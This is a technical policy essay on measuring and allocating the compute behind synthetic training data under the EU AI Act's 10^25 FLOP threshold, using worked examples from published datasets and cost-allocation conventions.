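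Nobody can work out the compute behind such text, because a web page rarely shows which model wrote it, how long the prompt was or how many drafts the author rejected. Writing a 1,000-token page would take about 2 × 10^12 FLOP for a generator with 1 billion active parameters and 8 × 10^14 for one with 400 billion. A reasoning model might also have produced thousands of tokens that its user never saw.

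Quality filters may increase the share of AI-written pages. In nearly all of Hugging Face's experiments, rewriting a document raised its score on one of the two web classifiers, which favours clean, well-structured text. A developer who selects pages with a similar classifier may favour AI-written text without meaning to. If the developer then rewrites those pages with a model, the total generation compute includes a known amount for the rewriting and an unknown amount for the original text.

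Pages that Common Crawl collected in 2013 cannot contain text from a modern language model, but recent snapshots contain both human and AI writing, and their dates cannot separate the two. If the rest of a mixture includes recent web pages, the developer's figure for its synthetic share is therefore a minimum.

This is a good reason not to count the compute behind scraped text, which the EU guidelines already exclude under their exemption for public data. The reason does not apply to text that a developer generates on its own machines. Recital 111 also requires an intention to improve a future model, which someone who publishes a chatbot's article usually doesn't have.

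### Is there a direct connection to the mixture?

These projects show that developers can trace synthetic text back to the work that produced it, which contradicts Microsoft's claim if Microsoft means that they cannot. FinePhrase came from one generator, four prompts and a known set of web documents, and almost everything the final run produced went into the dataset. A developer who trains a model on all of FinePhrase can therefore connect the text in the mixture very directly to the generator's work.

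Microsoft's claim is easier to defend if it means that generation compute is a poor guide to how much synthetic text a model trained on. REWIRE, another dataset of rewritten web pages, has 400 billion tokens, somewhat fewer than FinePhrase. Generating it took a 70-billion-parameter model and about 352,000 GPU-hours, 24 times as many as the final FinePhrase run. The extra compute did not produce better text, since models trained on REWIRE scored lower in Hugging Face's tests. Compute is an even weaker guide because the developer chooses the mixture weights after generation and can use the same text as 10% or 60% of the mixture.

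The connection is weakest for experiments, and the European Commission already excludes most of that compute. If Hugging Face had kept its data private and trained a large model on it, the 111,000 hours of experiments would probably have been excluded as failed experiments or exploratory research, but the 14,700 hours of the final run would have counted. So the example supports Microsoft's claim mainly for compute that a provider would not have to report.

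Reused data is harder to count under the Commission's approach. A provider that trains a second model on an old private dataset uses no new compute to generate the text, yet the text contributes as much to that model as it did to the first. Counting only the new generation compute would therefore give a different total from counting the compute behind the text the second model learned from.

### Does the whole dataset end up in the mixture?

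Microsoft's other claim is easier to check, because several developers have published how much text they generated and how much of it they used. The shares in this table are calculated from their figures.

| Synthetic text | Amount generated | Amount used | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinePhrase, final run | 4 versions of 339 million documents | 1.35 billion samples in the dataset | Nearly all |
| Trinity Large | Over 8 trillion tokens | 17 of the 20 trillion tokens in the mix, including human-written text | 85%, if the mix contained all the synthetic text |
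| Nemotron 3 Nano, science questions with long reasoning | Samples from 9 million documents | 4.3 million samples | 48% |
| Nemotron-CC, high-quality subset | 1.87 trillion tokens after cleaning | 0.5 trillion tokens | 27% |
| Nemotron-CC's best synthetic text, in Datology AI's test of an 8-billion-parameter model | 1.5 trillion tokens | 72 billion tokens | 5% |

As Microsoft expected, the new model in most of these cases did not train on all of the generated text. For Trinity Large, the true share used could be lower than 85%, because Sirovatka and colleagues do not give the amount of synthetic text in the mix. FinePhrase's figure is the share kept in the dataset, and a developer who uses the dataset can still leave some of that text out.

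But the lowest shares come from short training runs. Datology AI needed only a sample to compare datasets. Su and colleagues made their high-quality subset for runs of about 1 trillion tokens, which are short enough to use only the best text. For the 15-trillion-token run, they used a version of the full dataset and still had to repeat some of it.

Long training runs use up good text quickly. Su and colleagues cite earlier research that found diminishing returns from repeating data after about four passes, and they generated several versions of each high-quality page partly to have more unique text. A developer short of good text has little reason to leave good synthetic data unused. Microsoft's claim was about large pre-training runs, where a whole dataset is most likely to end up in the mixture.

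Nemotron 3 Nano is the best counterexample, since it trained on 25 trillion tokens and NVIDIA still left out about half of the science questions with long reasoning that it had generated. NVIDIA ordered the source documents so that the first ones covered as many subjects as possible. It generated samples for 9 million documents but used only the first 4.5 million, of which 4.3 million ended up as training examples. The share of generated tokens that reached training was even smaller, because the generator, a reasoning model with 235 billion parameters, could use up to 8,192 tokens to think of each question, and the finished example kept the question but not the reasoning behind it. For a simpler set of questions and answers, NVIDIA used all 9 million documents.

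A published dataset may also differ from the one a model trained on. After training had begun, NVIDIA noticed that its filters had let through translated advertisements and everyday conversations. It filtered the data again before releasing it, which removed about 10.6% of the tokens. Someone who compared the generator's output with the public release would wrongly conclude that the removed text had not been part of the data for Nemotron 3 Nano.

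## How large is generation compute beside training compute?

Generation compute can range from a few percent of training compute to several times as much. The ratio depends mainly on how big the generator is compared with the new model, and on how many tokens the generator processes for each token that ends up in training.

### Working out the ratio

Training a model with P parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × P × D operations. Running a generator with G parameters takes about 2 × G × T, where T is the number of tokens it reads and writes. Dividing generation compute by training compute gives

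R = (1/3) × (G / P) × (T / D)

For mixture-of-experts models, G and P count only the parameters used on each token. Qwen3-235B, for example, has 235 billion parameters but uses about 22 billion per token, so running it takes about as much compute as running an ordinary model a tenth of its size.

T depends on how the developer makes and uses the text. Suppose that the new model trains on S synthetic tokens in total, passing through the synthetic dataset e times. The dataset then has S / e tokens. If the keep rate is k, the generator has to write S / (e × k) tokens of finished text to fill it. For each of those tokens, it also reads q tokens of instructions and source material and writes h tokens of hidden reasoning, which never appear in the finished text. Therefore

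T = S × (1 + q + h) / (e × k)

Here k applies only to finished text, so that the formula doesn't count the hidden reasoning twice.

R grows tenfold if the generator is ten times as large, or if the keep rate is 10% instead of 100%. Hidden reasoning can have an even bigger effect. If a model generates 2,000 reasoning tokens before it writes a 100-token question, h is 20 and the question takes 21 times as much compute as it would without the reasoning. Long prompts matter less when the generator writes several versions of a passage from the same prompt, because the software can process the prompt once and reuse the stored results.

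Using a small generator or repeating data lowers the ratio of generation compute to training compute. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper from the French company Pleias and several universities, cites Datology AI's finding that rephrasing models bring diminishing returns beyond about 3 billion parameters. A developer who rephrases web pages to train a 300-billion-parameter model may therefore gain little from a generator larger than about 3 billion parameters, a hundredth of the model's size. Training on the same synthetic text four times instead of once quadruples the training compute but adds no generation compute.

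The formula leaves out the compute for scoring the output, which is minor if the developer uses a small classifier. According to *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, scoring and filtering 15 trillion tokens of web text for the FineWeb-Edu dataset took about 6,000 hours on H100 chips. But if the developer uses a model as large as the generator to grade every passage, scoring takes about as many operations as generating the text.

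### A model just below the threshold

Consider a model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens. Its training compute is

6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP

which is 10% below the EU's threshold for systemic-risk models. Three trillion of the training tokens came from a private dataset written by a generator with 70 billion parameters. If the developer kept everything the generator wrote, and ignoring the prompts, generation took

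2 × 7 × 10^10 × 3 × 10^12 = 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP

The total is 9.42 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the threshold. If only 25% of the generated text is kept, the generator has to write 12 trillion tokens. That takes 1.68 × 10^24 FLOP and brings the total to about 1.07 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The new model's size, training data and capabilities are the same in both cases, unless the stricter selection improves the text.

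The table shows how other choices change the result. Each row assumes no prompt, no hidden reasoning and one pass through the data unless otherwise noted.

| How the developer made the 3 trillion training tokens | Generation compute (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | Over 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept everything | 4.2 × 10^23 | 9.42 × 10^24 | No |
| Kept 25% | 1.68 × 10^24 | 1.07 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Kept everything, reading one token for each token written | 8.4 × 10^23 | 9.84 × 10^24 | No |
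| Kept everything, reading three tokens for each token written | 1.68 × 10^24 | 1.07 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Kept 25%, reading one token for each token written | 3.36 × 10^24 | 1.24 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Kept everything, with four hidden reasoning tokens for each finished token | 2.1 × 10^24 | 1.11 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Kept 25%, with a 3-billion-parameter generator | 7.2 × 10^22 | 9.07 × 10^24 | No |
| Kept 25%, and trained on each token four times | 4.2 × 10^23 | 9.42 × 10^24 | No |

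FinePhrase's generator processed about three prompt tokens for each token it generated. At that ratio, prompts alone can take this model over the 10^25 threshold even if the developer keeps all the output. Without prompts or hidden reasoning, the total reaches 10^25 when the developer keeps only 42% of the output.

Counting generation compute changes a model's status only if its training compute is already close to the threshold. If generation compute is 4.7% of training compute, as in the first row, the training run alone must use at least 9.55 × 10^24 FLOP for the total to reach the threshold. At 18.7%, as in the second row, it must use at least 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

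In the second row, generation makes up 16% of the total, about half of the 30% margin of error that the EU allows on the whole count. That margin is for estimates made in good faith, though, so a provider probably couldn't use it to justify leaving out generation compute it knew about.

### Phi-4

The best-known estimate for a real model is for Microsoft's phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters and used synthetic data throughout its training (Abdin, Aneja and colleagues, *Phi-4 Technical Report*, 2024). Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind say OpenAI's GPT-4o generated the data, and estimate that generating it took about 25% as much compute as pre-training phi-4.

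Their article doesn't show how they reached this figure, but phi-4's data mixture allows a rough check. Microsoft trained the model on about 10 trillion tokens, which takes 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. A quarter of that is 2.1 × 10^23. Synthetic text made up 40% of the training tokens and rewritten web pages another 15%. Each source had only about 290 billion unique tokens, so Microsoft trained on the synthetic text roughly 14 times and the rewritten pages roughly 5 times.

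OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-4o. If GPT-4o generated those 580 billion unique tokens once and processed nothing else, the 25% estimate implies that it uses about 180 billion parameters per token. If it processed twice as many tokens, because of prompts and rejected text, the implied size is 90 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI and its partners can tell which is closer, and a different model may have generated some of the text. The 25% estimate is therefore plausible but could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

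Epoch AI describes phi-4 as a relatively extreme example because so much of its training data was synthetic. The size of its generator is also extreme, since at 180 billion parameters it would be 13 times as large as phi-4. Training on the same generated text more than once kept generation compute lower relative to pre-training compute. If Microsoft had generated new text for all 5.5 trillion synthetic and rewritten training tokens, generation would have taken more than twice as much compute as pre-training.

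Counting generation compute does not bring phi-4 up to the systemic-risk threshold. Its pre-training and generation together come to about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of that threshold.

### Projects that itemise their compute

Pleias has published one of the most detailed accounts of compute use. Its SYNTH dataset contains almost 80 billion tokens, generated from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles with models of 8 and 12 billion parameters. The team collected the records of every computing job in the project, including development runs. The jobs used 16,044 hours on H100 chips, of which 10,804 went to generation, 4,936 to training, and the rest to fine-tuning, evaluation and searching for related passages.

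Producing the final dataset took 6,145 hours, more than seven times the 843 hours spent pre-training a model with about 600 million parameters on it. Pleias divides the dataset's hours equally among the four models it trained on the data. This model's share is 1,536 hours, nearly twice the hours used to train it. That share gets smaller each time someone trains another model on the data.

The ratio is so high because the main generator had 20 times as many parameters as the new model. For a 12-billion-parameter generator that writes 80 billion tokens and a new model that trains on 158 billion, as this one did, the formula gives a ratio of 3.4. If the new model had 100 billion parameters and the token counts stayed the same, the ratio would be 0.02.

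Pleias's hours don't include Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the examples that taught the generators their task. Gemini wrote about 133 million tokens in 81,264 calls. Google has not disclosed Gemini's size, but even if it used 50 times as many parameters per token as the main generator, writing those tokens would add only about 8% to the operations for writing the dataset. An undisclosed generator is a bigger problem when it writes the training data, as with phi-4, than when it writes only the examples.

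*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) introduces SynPro, a method with a lower ratio. Its data pipeline took 26.7% of all H100 hours for a model with 400 million parameters and 19.2% for one with 1.1 billion. These shares equal 36% and 24% of the hours used for pre-training alone. The pipeline also selects text, so the figures for generation alone are lower. As the formula predicts, the larger model had the lower ratio.

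The largest project with a published figure is Arcee AI's Trinity Large, for which Datology AI generated over 8 trillion tokens. According to *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training*, this took more than a million H100 hours, on clusters of up to 2,048 chips running for about a month. Trinity Large uses about 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters on each token, so training it on 17 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The article doesn't give the chips' utilisation rate, but a million H100 hours is 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP at 10% of peak speed and 1.4 × 10^24 at 40%. At those rates, generation would have taken between about a quarter of the training compute and slightly more than all of it.

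*Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* argues that developers of open models should use four times as much compute for data as for training. If better data lets a developer reach the same capability with 1/m of the training compute, the developer can use up to the remaining 1 − 1/m for data without increasing total compute. The article finds values of m between 6 and 9 in several projects. At m = 6, up to 83% of the original compute can go to data.

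This is a limit on what developers could profitably spend, and is only weak evidence of how much compute generation needs. FineWeb-Edu has one of the highest values, about 7.9, and its gains came from filtering web pages. The whole project, including all its experiments, took about 80,000 H100 hours, under a tenth of what Trinity Large's synthetic data took. The comparisons also start from fairly ordinary web data, so a developer who already filters carefully would gain less. SYNTH is the article's main example of a project that put most of its compute into data, with 95% going to data work and 5% to final training. In Pleias's later accounts, which include development runs, generation took 67% and training 31%.

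### Why chip-hours can mislead

Developers can estimate generation compute, like training compute, from token counts or chip-hours. Chip-hour estimates depend on utilisation, which is often much lower in generation than in training.

During training, a chip processes thousands of tokens at once, so it can fetch a parameter from memory and use it for many tokens. During generation, a model has to finish each token before starting the next, and it needs all of its active parameters again for each one. If the chip is generating only one passage, it spends nearly all its time waiting for parameters to arrive from memory.

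Writing many passages at once uses the chip more efficiently, because it can fetch each parameter once and use it for all of them. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second but fetch only about 3.35 trillion bytes. A parameter usually takes up two bytes, and each passage needs about two operations per parameter for each new token. The chip therefore has to work on roughly 300 passages at once before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Each passage also has its own stored results, which take up memory and grow with the passage's length, and the chip has to fetch them again for every new token. Reading a prompt is more efficient, since the generator can process all of its tokens together.

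For SYNTH, the two methods give estimates that differ by more than a factor of two. Pleias didn't record utilisation for every job, so it assumed 20% and estimated that producing the final dataset took 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP. Counting only the 80 billion generated tokens, at 12 billion parameters, gives 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, which would mean the chips ran at about 9% of their peak. Input tokens probably explain part of the difference, since many prompts included source passages, sometimes as many as ten.

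FinePhrase's published speed and token counts imply a utilisation of about 12%, counting tokens read as well as tokens generated. A provider that applied a typical training figure of 40% to the same chip-hours would overestimate the compute by more than a factor of three. For training, Erben and colleagues found an average factor of 1.4.

A provider that knows its generator's size and has records of all the tokens it processed, including rejected text and hidden reasoning, should therefore trust the token count more than chip-hours. Chip-hours still give an upper limit, because the chips cannot have performed more operations than their peak speed allows. Ratios based on hours, such as those for SynPro, probably overstate generation's share of the operations.

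### Text generated during reinforcement learning

Models also generate text during reinforcement learning, when they write answers and learn from the scores. Unlike with a pre-training dataset, the model being trained writes this text itself. The answers are useful mainly while the model is still similar to the version that wrote them, so developers can rarely divide the generation compute among several models the way Pleias did with SYNTH.

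Since the generator and the model being trained are the same size, generating a token takes a third as much compute as training on it. If the model trains once on everything the generator writes, generation accounts for a quarter of the compute, not counting prompts and scoring. If the developer discards half of the answers, generation accounts for 40%. Generation takes up a larger share of the time. If the chips run at 10% of their peak while generating and 40% while training, generation takes 57% of the hours even when the developer keeps every answer.

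Generation can use far more compute than training if a system searches through many possibilities before each step. Erben and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to explore possible continuations and choose a move, and about 10^11 FLOP to train on that move, a ratio of 540 to 1. Language models that write complete answers without such a search have much lower ratios.

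Estimates of the total compute for reinforcement learning vary widely. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1-Zero model to reason by applying only reinforcement learning to an existing model. Epoch AI estimates that this took one-fifth as much compute as pre-training the existing model. According to *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training*, the reinforcement learning took about 100,000 GPU-hours on H800 chips, which perform calculations about as fast as H100s.

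These figures are hard to reconcile. The existing model uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. In the usual 16-bit format, 100,000 chip-hours come to only 11% of that even at full speed, and to 2% to 4% at a utilisation of 20% to 40%. An 8-bit format can double the speed, but the chips would still have needed to run at over 90% of their peak to reach one-fifth. The 2% to 4% range is more likely, and generation would then account for around 1% of pre-training compute if the model trained once on each answer.

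Compute for post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, has been growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models had until recently used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, new methods for training models to reason made it worthwhile to use much more compute for post-training. The article cites an estimate that this compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would match an unchanged pre-training budget in eight months, so the growth could not last. Epoch AI expected it to slow within little more than a year.

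For a model near the threshold, reinforcement learning can matter as much as synthetic pre-training data. If the developer of the 100-billion-parameter model used an additional 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning, equal to 20% of the model's training compute, the total would pass 10^25 FLOP even without any synthetic text in the pre-training mixture. Generation would account for at least a quarter of that addition, or 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is slightly more than the compute used to generate 3 trillion tokens with the 70-billion-parameter model.

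## Can generation compute be assigned to part of a dataset?

To assign generation compute to part of a dataset, a developer first has to measure how many operations the generator used, which depends on having records. If some of those operations served several parts of the dataset or several models, the developer also needs a rule for allocating them, and reasonable rules can give different answers from the same records. In *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, Microsoft calls isolating this compute technically infeasible but doesn't distinguish between measuring it and allocating it.

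### Logging a generator's work

A developer that runs its own generator can calculate the compute for each batch of text as 2 × P × T, where P is the model's active parameter count and T is the number of tokens read and written. It needs to log both numbers, along with which model it ran and an identifier for the computing job. The count of tokens written must include hidden reasoning and any passages that a filter later removes, so the developer has to record it before filtering.

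Suppose a developer makes a dataset of 2.5 trillion tokens in two batches and keeps everything.

| Batch | Generator's parameters | Tokens read | Tokens written | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems with solutions | 70 billion | 0.2 trillion | 0.5 trillion | 9.8 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Rephrased web pages | 3 billion | 2 trillion | 2 trillion | 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP |

The maths problems make up 20% of the text but took 80% of the compute. If the developer knew only the total compute and split it evenly across tokens, it would assign the maths problems 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, a quarter of the correct figure.

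In *It's All Training*, Pleias used its job records to separate the generation hours that produced the final SYNTH dataset from those used for development. At least 4,660 of the 10,804 hours went to development.

The published accounts don't divide the final dataset's hours among its parts, such as arithmetic and creative writing. But Pleias kept separate counts by task for the training examples it got from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini generated 29.6 million tokens for creative writing in 14,584 calls, and 6.9 million tokens for arithmetic in 6,927 calls. These counts aren't enough to calculate the compute, because they leave out input tokens and because Google has not disclosed the model's size.

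Some of the work on SYNTH served more than one part of the dataset. A model wrote questions about Wikipedia passages, and Pleias used them in one part to train models to answer from memory. Pleias then reused the same questions in another part, where the model being trained can consult up to ten passages. A log can show how much compute it took to write the questions, but not how much of that compute to assign to each part.

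### When part of the record is missing

Developers that use a closed external service usually pay by the token, so they know how many tokens they bought, but they may not know how many parameters the service uses per token. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes estimating the compute from context and from its market price, and compares this to the "fair value" estimates that companies use in financial accounting for assets whose value they cannot observe directly.

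For example, suppose a service charges $2 per million tokens and an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour. If the whole price paid for computing, a million tokens would take one chip-hour. At 10% of its peak speed, the chip performs about 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP in that hour, or 3.6 × 10^11 per token, which implies a model with about 180 billion active parameters. That estimate would halve if half the price were profit, and double if the chip ran at 20% of its peak. It could easily be several times too high or too low, especially if the service sells below cost to attract customers.

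A developer that buys a finished dataset may know even less, since the supplier may not disclose the generator, the prompts or how much text it rejected. The AI Office recognised this problem in its April 2025 draft. The most useful record would be the supplier's figure for the compute used to make the dataset, which a buyer could require in the contract. With that figure, the buyer wouldn't need the prompts or rejected text, which the supplier may want to keep secret.

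UltraFeedback, a collection of scored answers that developers use to teach models which answers people prefer, is harder because 17 models contributed to it. Calculating the generation compute would require multiplying each model's active parameters by the tokens it processed and adding up the 17 results, but that information is not public for many of the models. Several answers may also share the same scoring compute, because *UltraFeedback* (2023), the paper that introduced the dataset, recommends rating several answers at the same time.

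For preference data like this, though, even a very poor estimate would hardly affect the total. Erben and colleagues describe a similar process for Tülu 405B, a model that the research institute AllenAI trained on about 150 million tokens of preference data. If a generator with 1 trillion active parameters had written 17 times that many tokens, it would have used about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 0.01% of the 4 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the model Tülu was built on. Missing information about generators matters much more for pre-training data, because generators may write trillions of tokens of it.

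Developers can also lose track of which model wrote each passage when they filter batches, remove duplicates and shuffle what is left into a single collection. Unless each passage carries a lineage tag, an identifier for the batch it came from, this information may be impossible to recover. If two batches contain nearly the same passage and the developer deletes one copy, the remaining tag identifies only one of the batches. If one model rewrites another's text, the tag has to lead back to both models.

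Lineage tags take up little space. An eight-byte tag for each of FinePhrase's 1.35 billion samples would need about 11 gigabytes, while the text takes up roughly 2 terabytes at four bytes per token. It is harder to make sure that every program in the process preserves the tags.

| Situation | What may be unknown | Record needed |
|---|---|---|
| The developer runs its own generator | Tokens that filters removed | Model, active parameters, all tokens read and written, job identifier |
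| The developer uses a closed service | The model's active parameters | Token counts by batch, and the model's size or compute per token from its owner |
| The developer buys a dataset | The generator, prompts and rejected text | The supplier's total compute for the dataset |
| Many models contribute | Which model wrote which passage | Model name and token counts for each passage, including rejected ones |
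| The developer filters and merges batches | Which batch a passage came from | A tag that stays with the passage and leads to the batch's log |

Chip-hours can't always replace these records, because they don't separate generation from training when both run on the same chips.

### Variable rejection rates

Erben and colleagues also object to attributing generation compute because the same finished answer could have taken very different amounts of compute. A developer may generate 10 answers and keep the best, or generate 100 and keep the top 1%. They conclude that establishing a consistent figure per sample is impossible.

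Suppose a generator with 70 billion parameters writes answers of 1,000 tokens each. Each answer takes 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP, not counting the prompt. Keeping one answer in ten raises the compute per kept answer to 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP, and keeping one in a hundred raises it to 1.4 × 10^16. Someone who has only the finished dataset cannot tell which figure applies.

But a developer with a log of the whole batch doesn't need a figure for each sample. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include all generated text in the count, even text the developer discards. The developer can add up every token the generator processed, multiply by twice the generator's active parameters, and get the right total whatever the rejection rate was. The objection is therefore weak for data that a developer generates itself, though it remains strong for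 bought datasets.

A compute figure for each sample would matter if a law counted only the compute behind the text a developer kept. The law would then have to specify how to treat failed attempts. Suppose a generator tries each maths problem until a checker accepts the answer or the developer gives up. One problem takes 2 attempts, another takes 50, and the developer abandons a third after 100 failures. The 152 attempts produce two accepted answers. An equal split assigns 76 attempts to each answer, though one took 2 and the other 50. Assigning each answer only its own attempts leaves 100 that don't belong to any answer in the dataset.

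### Is it technically infeasible?

Microsoft's claim is wrong as a general statement. With existing technology, a developer that runs its own generator and logs each batch can calculate the compute for that batch by simple multiplication. If a passage keeps its batch tag, the developer can also tell which batch's compute figure applies to it.

The claim is more convincing when a developer has only the total hours for a shared cluster, or bought data from a supplier who won't disclose how it was made. It also holds for old datasets whose logs no longer exist. Developers can avoid most of these problems for new datasets by keeping records from the start, but they still depend on other companies for the size of a closed model or the history of a bought dataset.

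Microsoft refers to portions of a dataset that "may have been synthetically generated", so it may also have been thinking of developers who don't know which passages a model wrote. This is a problem for web pages, but the EU exempts publicly accessible synthetic data. A developer should usually know which text it generated itself. Microsoft's report on phi-4 separates synthetic text and rewritten web pages from the other training data and gives the number of unique tokens in each.

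The EU rule also requires less than Microsoft's wording suggests. A provider that trains one model on a private dataset counts the compute used to generate whole batches, so it needs to know which batches it used, but not how much compute went into the passages kept after filtering.

Elsewhere in *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, Microsoft asks the AI Office to let companies use "robust estimation methods" for training compute, as long as they can explain their calculations. It does not say why the same approach couldn't work for generation compute.

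### Discarded samples and failed experiments

Even with complete logs, a provider has to decide which batches belong to a dataset. The European Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate discarded samples, but not the compute used for failed experiments, which help only through "lessons learnt by humans".

These two descriptions can fit the same work. Suppose a developer tries five prompts and has a 70-billion-parameter generator write 200 billion tokens with each. It trains a small model on each set of text, finds that the fourth prompt works best, and uses only that prompt's text for the final model. Ignoring the tokens read, generation took 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP per prompt and 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP for all five.

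The developer could say that it ran four failed experiments and count only 2.8 × 10^22. A regulator could reply that the developer generated a trillion tokens and selected the best fifth, as it might select 10 samples out of 100, so the whole 1.4 × 10^23 counts. The logs could not resolve this disagreement, because the operations are the same under both descriptions.

The Commission's reasons partly support the developer. The four rejected sets helped a person choose a prompt, and the generator could have written the fourth set without them. But the generator could also have written the 10 best samples out of 100 without the other 90. In both cases, the developer needed the rejected text for comparison.

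It may also matter whether a person or a program chooses the text. If a program tests the five prompts and automatically passes the best text on to training, no person has to learn anything from the other four. The exclusion for human lessons would then be hard to apply, and counting the compute for all five sets seems closer to the Commission's wording.

If the developer discards all 200 billion tokens from the failed first prompt, it may be able to exclude the 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP used to generate them. But if it keeps the best 1%, it hasn't discarded all the results, and the rule on discarded samples seems to require counting the full amount. This would give a developer near the threshold a reason to throw away useful text.

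Experts disagree about whether to exclude experiments. Erben and colleagues recommend leaving out discarded branches of development, which they see as contributing more to general progress than to a particular model. Casper and colleagues argue that such exclusions let developers leave out substantial parts of a project, and would instead count all the technical work that leads to the final system. But they accept that some ambiguity about which model research belongs to is inevitable, because companies never completely isolate their research.

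A developer could reduce the ambiguity by labelling each job as an experiment or as production before it starts, and relabelling an experiment as production if any of its text enters the final mixture. This would make it harder to reclassify production as a failed experiment. It wouldn't settle the case of the five prompts, where the developer may not know in advance whether it will use any of the text.

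### Dividing a run between two models

Suppose a generation run takes 1.68 × 10^24 FLOP and yields 3 trillion tokens after filtering. Model A trains on all of them and model B on 1 trillion, each in a single pass. Even with complete logs and private data, there are several ways to assign the compute.

| Allocation rule | Model A (FLOP) | Model B (FLOP) | Sum (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge each model the full cost | 1.68 × 10^24 | 1.68 × 10^24 | 3.36 × 10^24 |
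| Charge each model for the kept tokens it uses | 1.68 × 10^24 | 5.6 × 10^23 | 2.24 × 10^24 |
| Split one total in proportion to use | 1.26 × 10^24 | 4.2 × 10^23 | 1.68 × 10^24 |
| Charge the first user, here model A | 1.68 × 10^24 | 0 | 1.68 × 10^24 |
| Shapley split, if generation is divisible | 1.4 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 1.68 × 10^24 |
| Shapley split, if generation is not divisible | 8.4 × 10^23 | 8.4 × 10^23 | 1.68 × 10^24 |

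Assigning compute by tokens used means dividing the run's compute by the 3 trillion kept tokens, which gives 5.6 × 10^11 FLOP per token. This rule double-counts the trillion tokens that both models use. A proportional split avoids this by dividing the run's compute across 4 trillion tokens of training, three-quarters of them for model A.

The Shapley split comes from game theory, where it is used to share the costs of a joint project. It adds the users one at a time, assigns each the extra compute its use requires, and averages the results over every possible order. If A comes first, it gets the full 1.68 × 10^24 and B gets nothing. If B comes first, it gets 5.6 × 10^23 for its trillion tokens and A gets the remaining 1.12 × 10^24. The averages are 1.4 × 10^24 for A and 2.8 × 10^23 for B.

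This assumes that the developer could have generated B's trillion tokens in a run a third as large. That is reasonable if B uses a random third of the data. But if B uses the best third, the developer may have needed the whole run to find it. In that case, whichever model is counted first adds 1.68 × 10^24 to the compute total and the other adds nothing, so each is assigned half.

Whether a model exceeds the threshold can depend on the rule used. If training each model takes 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, model B exceeds 10^25 only when it is assigned all of the generation compute. Model A exceeds it under every rule in the table except the equal Shapley split.

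Rules that divide a single total are useful for adding up the energy use of several models, because they don't count anything twice. They work less well for a threshold that applies to each model separately. Suppose the developer trains a third model on all 3 trillion tokens. Under a proportional split, model A's share would fall from 1.26 × 10^24 to 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and its total would fall to 9.72 × 10^24. Model A would drop below the threshold without any change to its data or capabilities.

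The European Commission gives no rule for data that several models share. Its rule on private data could require counting the whole run for model B, if the 2 trillion tokens that model B doesn't use count as discarded. It could also require counting only the compute for model B's own trillion tokens and the text rejected while producing them, which is 5.6 × 10^23. Under either reading, the figure is not reduced if another model used the same text.

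The Commission's rule for reused parameters supports this approach. If a developer builds several models from the parameters of one earlier model, each new model's total includes all the compute used to train the earlier one. The guidelines therefore already allow the same operations to count more than once.

### Conventions for shared costs

Accountants have long dealt with the same problem. An oil refinery makes petrol, diesel and other products from the same crude oil, and no measurement can show how much of the crude's price belongs to each. Companies usually divide such joint costs by a physical quantity, such as volume, or by the products' sales value. Either method can be acceptable if the company applies it consistently, but the resulting split is a convention.

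Life-cycle assessment, which estimates the environmental effects of products, has a more definite procedure. Under the international standard ISO 14044, analysts should avoid allocation where they can, for example by splitting a process into smaller ones and measuring each. If that is impossible, they should divide the effects according to physical relationships between the products. They should use other relationships, such as economic value, only as a last resort.

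For synthetic data, following this order would mean first logging each batch's compute separately, so that most of it does not need to be allocated. A developer could then split the compute for shared work, such as writing SYNTH's reused questions, in proportion to the number of tokens or samples in each part of the dataset. Splitting it by economic value would be harder, since a private dataset usually has no market price.

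Life-cycle assessment also has a version of the first-user rule. The "cut-off" approach to recycling assigns the effects of producing the raw material to the first product, and none of them to a later product made from the recycled material. A developer could easily exploit such a rule to stay under a compute threshold by training a small model on the dataset first, assigning it all 1.68 × 10^24 FLOP, and then training a much larger model on the same text without counting any of that compute.

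Pleias split SYNTH's generation hours equally among four models, assigning 1,536 to each. Other conventions could assign one of them, a mixture-of-experts model, considerably fewer. According to *It's All Training*, that model trained on only about 50 billion tokens, less than one pass through the data, while the other three each trained on 158 to 199 billion. Dividing the hours in proportion to training tokens would give it about 520 hours. A Shapley split that ignores repeated passes would give it about 960, assuming the dataset has 80 billion tokens and that generation is divisible.

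## Can training compute or capability be assigned to part of a dataset?

A developer can count tokens to work out how much of a training run's compute went to one part of the data. Measuring how much that part contributed to the model's abilities is much harder, because it means comparing the model with one that the developer never trained.

### Dividing the training run by tokens

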